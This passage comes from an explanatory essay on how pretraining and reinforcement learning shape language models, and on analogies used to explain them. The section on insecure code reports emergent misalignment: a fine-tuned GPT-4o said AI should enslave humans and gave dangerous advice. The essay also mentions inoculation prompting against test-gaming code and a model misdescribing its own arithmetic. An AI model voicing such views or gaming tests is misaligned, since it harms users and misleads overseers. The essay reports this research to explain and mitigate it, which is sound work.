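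The researchers then compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which had raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The two models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens of an answer, and after that they were similar when the preceding text was the same. When the base model continued an opening that the trained model had written, it did about as well as the trained model. In this case, reinforcement learning seems mainly to have taught the model how to begin an answer.

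The word works because of the training text. Olmo's developers had ended pretraining with a stage of selected text, often called mid-training, which included reasoning written by other models. "Okay" opened 83% of these passages. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mid-training text and trained the model again. Starting answers with "Chicken" had previously given an accuracy of 2.4%, because the model tended to write about chicken instead of solving the problem. After the change, it gave 37.2%, about the same as "Okay". (These figures are lower than the earlier ones because the researchers used a tenth as much mid-training text.)

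These results partly support the view that the pretraining objective explains the ability. A model that has learned which kinds of text begin with "Okay" should continue that opening with careful reasoning. But the results also show why the name "base model" can mislead. Olmo learned by next-token prediction from text that included many worked solutions by other models, so its success is weaker evidence than GPT-3's of what a model can learn from ordinary web pages.

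In a more controlled experiment, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught small models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suits one type of puzzle. A model taught both methods chose between them at random and got about 80% right. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy on the longer puzzles rose to at least 95%. Models taught only one method levelled off at 50 or 60%. The training also made the existing methods more reliable on longer puzzles, but no model developed a method it hadn't been shown.

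### Abilities just out of reach

Making single steps more reliable can have large effects. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right half the time. It will complete a ten-step solution about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough for training to reinforce the successes, but a thirty-step solution only about once in a billion. If training on ten-step problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will solve thirty-step problems 21% of the time. It could already do every step, but in practice it can now solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

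Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found this kind of gain in small models they trained from scratch. The models learned from artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, so the researchers knew exactly what they had practised. Reinforcement learning never raised the share of these problems that a model could solve in 128 attempts. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised that share for harder problems, including some with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond the base model's abilities.

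They also tested whether a model could transfer its skills to problems with a different setting, such as schools instead of zoos. Reinforcement learning failed if pretraining had included none of the simplest problems in the new setting, or only 0.1%. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, so pretraining had to cover the new setting, but only slightly.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, calls the question of whether reinforcement learning creates abilities "ill-posed" unless one specifies what the base model can already do. Qu defined two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The second adds three to the leading digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. Qu taught small models one or both operations, in some cases with examples that combined them, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each model. The table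 gives the accuracy of single attempts at combined problems.

| What the model learned first | Qwen3-1.7B, before and after | Gemma-3-1B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Both operations separately | 0%, 0% | 0%, 48% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6%, 45% | 55%, 98% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75%, 99% | 96%, 99% |

Reinforcement learning didn't help Qwen3, even though it could perform both operations perfectly, because it never combined them correctly and so never earned a reward. Gemma had also failed every problem in the initial test, but according to the training logs, it solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes seem to have been enough to start the improvement. Someone who saw only the test scores would have concluded that reinforcement learning created the ability in Gemma.

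Developers can also supply correct solutions that a model rarely or never finds. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all, fine-tuned it on a few solutions from a teacher model, then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems their models solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models' share, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. Because the new solutions came from a teacher, the gain doesn't show what rewards can do by themselves. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's solutions extends the range of problems a model can solve.

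Much longer training might achieve more. Cai and colleagues cite work in which long, carefully controlled runs increased the range of problems a model could solve, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* allows for modest real gains from sustained training. Yue and colleagues left the question open. The models in these studies are all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers rarely release the base versions needed for a comparison. The evidence therefore supports the view that short runs on familiar kinds of problem work mainly by selection, with some extension of abilities where the base model occasionally succeeds. It doesn't settle how far much more training could extend them.

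### Insecure code and harmful advice

Reinforcement learning rewards the behaviour that developers want to increase, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the training examples never mention. Betley and co-authors (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

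In their control experiments, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the effect didn't appear when they trained the model on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The assistant's code in the educational version was the same as in the original experiment, so the flawed code alone didn't cause the harmful answers.

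This is a good test of whether a training objective can explain behaviour, because both versions used the ordinary next-token loss, which has no term for what the model would say about humans and AI. A network that learned to write insecure code and otherwise stayed the same could have reached the same low loss as one that became broadly harmful.

One can explain the difference afterwards by asking what sort of writer would produce each reply. Suppose a malicious assistant hides a flaw in its code half the time, and a well-meaning one leaves a flaw by accident 1% of the time. Each flawed reply then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, three such replies raise them to 125 to 1. When a teacher asks for flawed code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the replies give no evidence about which kind the model should imitate. The example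 shows why the same code could have different effects, though gradient descent doesn't necessarily carry out this calculation, and nobody knows the right probabilities for a real model.

Miles Wang and co-authors at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for an explanation of this type. They compared a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning, and found some that had become more active and seemed to represent personas, or kinds of character. The feature most closely linked to the harmful answers responded strongly, in ordinary text, to the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. The model had apparently learned to represent such characters during pretraining because their words occur in the text it had to predict, and fine-tuning on insecure code made it more likely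 to write as one of them.

The explanation resembles the selection account of reinforcement learning. In both, a small amount of further training seems to have made an existing pattern more likely, and the pattern affected far more than the training examples covered. The explanation is also more useful than the objective alone, since developers can use it to decide which feature to monitor. Wang's group found that fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples largely undid the change.

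### Changing what an example implies

If the effect depends on what an example implies about the assistant, developers should be able to prevent it by changing only the request. Tan and co-authors (2025) and Wichers and co-authors (2025) tested this with a method called inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, they added an instruction that asked for the unwanted behaviour, such as an instruction to be malicious or to write code that only works on the given tests. They removed the instruction when they tested the model. Models trained with the instruction showed much less of the unwanted behaviour than models trained on the same replies without it.

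This makes sense given that the loss scores each token in its context. When the instruction asks for malicious replies, the model can predict them by following the instruction, so training is less likely to make it malicious in general. The method seems backwards if one assumes that a model becomes whatever its training rewards, since the developers asked for bad behaviour and then trained the model to produce it. The method is limited because developers must know what behaviour to ask for, and the model may still misbehave when a user gives it a similar instruction.

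The results pass the intervention test because they give developers a way to change a model's behaviour. But the models trained with and without the instruction had the same next-token objective and learned to produce the same replies. Predicting which model would give harmful answers would also have required knowing what the model was asked to do in each example and what it had already learned about the kinds of people who write such replies.

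## Analogies with simple rules, evolution and the brain

Even people who know how developers trained a model often can't predict what it will do, so they compare it with something more familiar. Those who expect a lot from language models point out that simple rules can produce complicated patterns, that natural selection produced minds, and that the human brain may be a prediction machine. Sceptics compare the models with phone autocomplete or a blurry copy of the web.

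### How to test an analogy

Someone who argues from analogy notes that two things are similar and that one has a further feature, then concludes that the other has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

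Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such arguments. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do too, because the logical similarity has nothing to do with why swans gather.

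Paul Bartha, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, therefore asks for a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the further feature being inferred, and for no known difference to break that connection in the new case. For example, physicists once made good progress by treating heat as a flowing fluid, but they later discovered that heat isn't conserved, as the theory of fluid flow requires. The two things needn't be made of similar parts, however. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding among different elements, so a network's lack of cells is no objection to comparing it with the brain.

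Three questions follow for any analogy with a language model:

1. Which relation does the analogy carry over, and does it hold in the familiar case?
2. Which differences could stop it from holding in a language model?
3. Does the analogy show that something is possible, or that it is so?

How similar the two things in an analogy must be depends on how someone uses it. If a sceptic claims that nothing optimised for one purpose can be good at another, a single counterexample such as WD-40 refutes the claim, even if it doesn't resemble a language model at all. But the argument that a model understands, because people do, works only if the two are alike in whatever produces understanding. Even a good argument of this kind usually gives a reason to investigate rather than settling the question. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity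 in the laboratory, suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment to test this.

### A pattern that moves

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead, which all update at once at each step. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram states the whole rule in terms of a cell's eight neighbours. If two of them are alive, the cell stays as it is. If three are alive, the cell is alive at the next step. Otherwise, it is dead at the next step.

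The table follows a pattern called a glider for four steps. Black squares are live cells.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
| Row 2 | □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
| Row 3 | ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
| Row 4 | □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

In the first step, the live cell in row 1 and the leftmost cell in row 3 die because each has only one live neighbour. The first cell in row 2 and the second in row 4 come alive because each has three. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right.

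Nothing in the rule is about movement, and no cell ever moves. But anyone who knows about gliders can predict that this one will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal after 4,000 steps, provided it doesn't run into anything. They need only its position and direction, and don't have to work through the steps.

Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* notes that the game is Turing complete, which means that a suitable starting pattern can carry out any computation that a computer program can. The grid can therefore add, even though each cell only responds to its neighbours. This is a counterexample to the idea that a system with a simple rule can do only simple things, and to the redescription fallacy in general. However, it shows only what is possible, because a grid filled at random won't do arithmetic unless someone arranges the cells into a calculator.

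### Predicting a system without simulating it

Stephen Wolfram, who studied many systems like the Game of Life, called some of them computationally irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that the fastest way to find the state of such a system after a million steps is to work through all million steps. (Bedau's weak emergence is a similar idea.) Wolfram suggested that irreducible systems in nature are the main reason complex systems are so hard to model.

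Israeli and Goldenfeld objected that scientists seldom want every detail. They tested this on the 256 simplest cellular automata. The Game of Life is a more complex member of the same family. Each of the 256 is a row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

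In rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes white. The result looks random, but it has a regularity on a larger scale. Working through the cases shows that three black cells in a row can appear only where there were five in a row one step earlier and nine in a row three steps earlier.

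We can divide the row into groups of three, count a group as black only if all its cells are black, and look at the row every third step. A group will be black only if it and both neighbouring groups were black the last time we looked. The groups therefore follow another of the 256 rules, number 128, which is easy to predict because any black region with white beside it shrinks steadily until it disappears. Rule 128 leaves out everything smaller than a group but describes the groups exactly.

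Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser description of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. They couldn't tell whether the other 16 have no such description or finding one would take more computing power. A coarser description also doesn't always make prediction easier. Rule 105, for instance, reduces to a rule that is about as complex.

There is much less evidence about systems known to be irreducible. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, which can also carry out any computation. They made it predictable by tracking the sequence white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces this sequence, so the prediction after the first step is always that it won't appear, which they admit is trivial. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex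 systems*, they argue that the rules governing large-scale behaviour tend to be simple, so the chance of finding a coarser description approaches certainty at large enough scales.

Ordinary physics offers a less artificial case. *Prediction* (2010) notes that an office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules and that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A heating engineer can still predict the room's temperature.

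Similarly, it may be possible to predict what a language model will be able to do even if the only way to find its weights is to train it. Nobody has shown that training is irreducible in this way, and the scaling laws already predict a model's loss without predicting any of its weights. But the work on cellular automata doesn't guarantee that a convenient description exists for what a developer wants to know, such as whether the next model will multiply correctly. The predictable properties may be of no interest, as they were with rule 110.

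### Where the complexity comes from

People often use the Game of Life, in which a simple rule applied many times produces behaviour that isn't specified in the rule, to argue that next-token prediction could produce intelligence. The most important difference is where the complexity comes from. A glider's entire history follows from the rule and five live cells, with no further input once the game has started, whereas pretraining takes in human writing from beginning to end. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on random tokens, the same objective and the same method of adjusting the weights wouldn't have taught it to translate French. Krakauer and colleagues make this contrast when they call language models "knowledge-in" systems.

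A defender of the analogy could count the training text as part of the starting pattern. A language model would then resemble a grid whose cells someone has arranged to form a calculator. This comparison is fairer, but the calculator can add mainly because of how the cells are arranged, and hardly at all because of the rule. Similarly, the training text, rather than next-token prediction, would explain much of what a model can do.

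Training can also produce structure that the text doesn't contain. Nanda's small network was given only sums and their answers, and it learned to add by rotating angles, a method that appeared nowhere in its data. The Game of Life shows that a process can generate structure nobody put in, but we can't infer from it how much of a language model's structure arose this way and how much came from the text.

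### Reproduction and arithmetic

Natural selection resembles training more than the Game of Life does, because selection and training both change a system according to how well it performs. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter *Astral Codex Ten*, makes this comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He thinks the "just" argument confuses levels of optimisation, which exist in people too.

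| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution favours survival and reproduction | Companies seek profit |
| Learning | The brain adjusts to predict what the senses will report next | Training adjusts the weights to predict the next token |
| Result | Knowledge and ways of solving problems | Internal representations and computations |

Evolution shaped the human brain by favouring whatever helped people survive and have children. But a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about having children, even as a distant goal. Alexander concludes that a model needn't be "thinking about" the next token either, in the sense of looking up which word fragments tend to follow which.

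Yudkowsky summed up the biology in the title of a 2007 essay, "Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers". People like sugar because ancestors who liked it got more energy. They still like it where it is cheap and bad for them, because they evolved a taste for sugar, not a habit of calculating how many descendants each meal will bring. Alexander gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, using a brain that evolved because it promoted reproduction.

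The relation between evolution and the brain carries over well to training and language models. A process can select for one thing and produce something that neither represents nor pursues it. Natural selection favoured reproduction and produced the ability to do algebra, so the inference from "developers trained it only to predict tokens" to "predicting tokens is all it does" isn't valid. The differences between brains and networks don't matter here, because the example only has to refute the general principle that a system does only what it was selected for.

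The differences between evolution and training matter a great deal if someone uses evolution to show that language models do think. Selection for reproduction produced bacteria and oak trees as well as humans, so the criterion alone doesn't predict that its products will be able to do algebra.

Alexander claims more than his analogy supports when he writes that the processes between the prediction algorithm and the low-level details look like "good, normal thinking" in both people and AIs. His example is doing maths by carrying the one. Claude 3.5 Haiku described its own addition this way, but Anthropic found that it uses a different method. Separating the levels, as he rightly does, shows where to look for a model's method of addition, but not what that method is.

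### Selection and gradient descent

Alexander concedes that the analogy with reproduction is "slightly off". Next-token prediction is how a model learns, so its proper counterpart is learning during a person's life, whereas evolution is the outer process that produced people. He uses evolution anyway because more readers accept that evolution shaped people than that brains are predictors.

Evolution produced general learners, but that is weak evidence that pretraining will do so, because a genome can store far less than a large network's weights. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution had to produce creatures that learn most of what they know. Gradient descent sets a network's weights directly, and GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two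 bytes each, which leaves plenty of room for memorised facts and local rules.

The two processes also find improvements differently. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, and selection then favours some of the results, whereas gradient descent calculates in which direction to change each weight. Gradient descent also gets much more feedback, because every training token provides some, while an animal's life affects selection mainly through how many descendants it leaves. These differences help explain why training takes months instead of millions of years, but they don't affect the counterexample. They would affect an argument about which solutions the two processes tend to find, because a solution that is easy to reach by small, calculated adjustments may be hard to reach by random mutation, and vice versa.

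One thought experiment is meant to make evolution more like pretraining. Breeders raise 100,000 chimpanzees in complete isolation, then give each adult unfinished texts from the web and have it choose the next word of each. Only the best 1% have offspring, and the breeders continue for a trillion years. Early generations might only favour "the" and "a". Later ones might complete "from time to" with "time", and much later ones might respond to grammar and to facts about the people who wrote the texts. One might conclude that the final generation would know a great deal about the human world.

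Nobody has run the chimpanzee-breeding experiment, so readers have to guess its result, and those who think good prediction requires knowledge will guess differently from those who don't. The chimpanzees can also perceive, remember and learn from the start, whereas a network starts with random weights. And their genome would be too small to pass on most of the facts they needed. The useful part of the story is that the breeders would know exactly what they had selected for but would still have to examine the animals to find out how they chose their words.

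### Genes and tokens

Grzankowski and colleagues draw their analogy from a different part of biology. George Williams in 1966 and Richard Dawkins in 1976 argued for the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that selection acts on genes and that organisms are built through them. Grzankowski and colleagues think that people who call models "just" next-token predictors make a similar error by assuming that how something is assembled explains everything about it.

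Grzankowski and colleagues base their case against the gene's-eye view partly on selfish genetic elements, pieces of DNA that spread by being copied more often than the rest of the genome. These elements can disrupt the genome they belong to, so biologists have to consider both selection among genes and selection for genomes that work as a whole. The philosopher David Hull accordingly distinguished replicators, which are copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose success in the world determines which replicators leave more copies. Grzankowski and colleagues say biologists generally agree that the gene's-eye view is no longer sufficient, though it still has defenders.

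In their analogy, tokens correspond to genes, and sentences and paragraphs to organisms. But the central relation is missing, because a sentence that predicts well doesn't pass on copies of its tokens the way a successful organism passes on copies of its genes. Training changes the network's weights, which have no clear place in the comparison. The analogy also has no obvious equivalent of a selfish genetic element, since tokens don't compete to be copied at the expense of their sentence.

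They also claim a "deep formal connection" between evolution and reinforcement learning. Suppose half of a population responds in way A and half in way B, and those who use A leave three times as many offspring. The share using A rises to 75% in the next generation, then 90%, then 96%. A learner that starts out equally likely to choose A or B, and triples the weight of A relative to B after each round, follows the same equation, so its probability of choosing A rises through the same values.

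That connection is real, but it fits post-training better than pretraining. GRPO, which is used in post-training, favours answers with above-average rewards, much as selection favours organisms that leave more offspring than average. The claim that Grzankowski and colleagues want to refute is mainly about pretraining, where the network doesn't pick a token and wait for a reward.

Their general point doesn't depend on the biology. Someone can know that a text is put together one token at a time without knowing how the network organises the text as a whole. Claude's rhyming couplets support this more directly than the analogy with genes does.

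### Whether people are predictors too

Alexander draws a closer comparison with predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. On this account, a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". He calls this an oversimplification but thinks it is basically true. If people are predictors and also understand things, being a predictor doesn't rule out understanding.

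That conditional is sound, and it is another counterexample to the "just" argument. But "people are predictors" can mean that the brain learns by predicting, that it predicts words while someone listens, or that accurate prediction is the only goal of understanding speech. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others.

There is good evidence that listeners' brains respond to how expected a word is. *The neurobiology of human sequential signal prediction* describes experiments with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks", in which the odd word produces a large electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds later. Researchers often measure expectedness by surprisal, which is the same as a language model's loss on a single token. In *The predictive brain*, Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 29 people listening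 to natural speech and found that it aligned with a language model's probabilities.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is strictly prediction, meaning that the brain represents a word before the person hears it. Neighbouring words are related, so brain activity that reflected only the words already heard would still contain some information about the next one.

A 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience* tested the stronger idea that comprehension is only predicting each word as well as possible. Linguists divide sentences into units called constituents, such as "the old sailor" and "mended the net" in "the old sailor mended the net". Because human working memory is limited, the researchers expected the brain to predict more precisely inside a constituent than across the boundary between two.

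*Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension* (Zou, Poeppel and Ding, 2025), an earlier conference abstract that appears to describe the same research, reports three experiments that measured the magnetic fields produced by listeners' brains. The researchers calculated the surprisal of each morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning, such as "sail" or "-or". The brain's response to surprisal was stronger for morphemes inside a constituent than for those just across a boundary, and the size of the difference depended on how certain the boundary was. Recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, made while people listened to English stories, confirmed the result.

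The finding is about how strongly the brain responded to surprisal, which is separate from the fact that words at the start of a phrase are often harder to guess. The Ernst Strüngmann Institute in Frankfurt, where one of the researchers works, concludes in its summary, ESI (2026), that during comprehension the brain balances accurate prediction against the effort it takes, rather than optimising for accuracy alone.

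This counts against the claim that the only goal of understanding speech is to predict the next word accurately. It doesn't show that the brain makes no predictions, since the experiments relied on its response to predictable and unpredictable morphemes. The experiments also didn't test Alexander's claim about learning, because the listeners already knew the language.

A language model that represents phrase structure can use it to predict the next token, although the summary's opening statement, that the brain is "not a 'next-word-prediction' machine", may also suggest that language models ignore it. The two systems differ more clearly in the pressures on them. A Transformer can compare the current token with every earlier one in its context window, and its training loss counts the first word of a phrase as much as any other, whereas a listener has to use memory sparingly. Tavano and Iaia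 (2026) note that it remains unclear whether people and language models rely on comparable information about sentence structure, even though both use context to predict.

Even if predictive coding is entirely right about learning, people learn from a very different stream of data. A child can reach for an object, ask a question or touch something hot, so its actions affect what it has to predict next. During pretraining, a base model can't choose or change the text it receives. A table of word counts can also predict the next word, so a shared prediction objective doesn't settle whether a language model has abilities like a person's or like the table's.

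### Autocomplete and the blurry JPEG

The comparison with autocomplete is used to draw the opposite conclusion from the shared objective, but it shows only that a next-word predictor can be shallow, which nobody disputes. The argument is that a language model's output must be shallow because the model predicts the next word, as a phone's keyboard does, and the keyboard's suggestions are shallow. That may well be true of a particular phone's suggestions, but they are shallow because the program is small and uses little context, and a large Transformer differs in both respects.

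"Autocomplete" can refer to more than one kind of program. Older keyboards relied largely on word counts, while Apple announced in 2023 that the iPhone's keyboard would use a Transformer. Calling a chatbot "autocomplete on steroids" may be right about its origins, but it doesn't explain how the chatbot differs from earlier autocomplete.

The writer Ted Chiang offered a more informative comparison in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a *New Yorker* essay from February 2023. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of an image's detail, and the software that displays it fills the gaps with something plausible. Chiang suggested that a language model similarly holds a compressed copy of the web. He compared its false statements to the mistakes of a photocopier that, when copying a floor plan, had labelled three rooms of different sizes with the same area. The copier had saved space by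 storing similar-looking parts of the plan only once, and the errors were easy to miss because the copies were sharp.

The link between prediction and compression is exact. A standard method called arithmetic coding turns any next-token predictor into a program for compressing text. A token to which the predictor gave probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 0.5 costs one bit and a token with a probability of 0.01 costs about 6.6. The average is the pretraining loss in different units. Training a network to predict a text and training it to compress the text are therefore the same task. (Arithmetic coding restores the text perfectly, as long as the recipient has the same network. Chiang was concerned with what the network can reproduce from its weights alone.)

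One part of the JPEG analogy fits language models well. A system with limited storage loses rare details and fills the gaps with likely ones, and language models make more errors about facts that appear rarely in their training text. Chiang also observed that ChatGPT seems to understand its sources partly because it rephrases them, as a good student would, whereas exact quotation would look like memorising. This is a fair warning that fluent paraphrase may not prove understanding.

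But compression doesn't always work like a JPEG, which can return only an approximation of the original picture. Nanda's network, for example, replaced its memorised sums with a general procedure that also worked on new ones. Chiang made the same point about a file containing a million sums, where the best compression would probably come from working out the principles of arithmetic and writing a calculator program. He thought GPT-3's mistakes with large numbers showed that it hadn't done this. That was a reasonable argument about GPT-3, but the evidence for it was the mistakes, not the JPEG analogy. Calling a model a compressed copy of the web doesn't settle whether it contains approximations of sums or a general method for adding.

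### One description, several mechanisms

A phone keyboard, a table of word counts and GPT-3 all predict the next word, and perhaps a person listening to a story does too, but that doesn't mean they work in the same way. Sceptics overlook this when they conclude from the keyboard that GPT-3 is shallow, and so do enthusiasts when they conclude from the listener that it understands.

El Ezzi's news article on the study by Kölbl and colleagues shows how easily this happens. El Ezzi writes that the study "strongly implies that both systems obey identical core mathematical laws" and that they arrive at exactly the same solutions for organising language. The study compared brain responses with a model's probabilities. Any two systems that have learned English well should treat "socks" as unlikely after "He spread the warm bread with", just as a mercury thermometer and a digital one should give the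 same reading.

Alexander comes closer to comparing mechanisms when he looks inside both systems. Claude represents its position in a line of text along a curve. He compares this with research on brain cells that help track a person's location, whose combined activity forms a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. This comparison is better evidence than similar outputs, but it is still weak. Curved shapes may just be a convenient way to represent a position, and two systems could use them in different calculations. In Claude, researchers could change a representation and check whether its answer changed as expected. To claim that the brain uses the same mechanism, they would need a comparable experiment on the brain.
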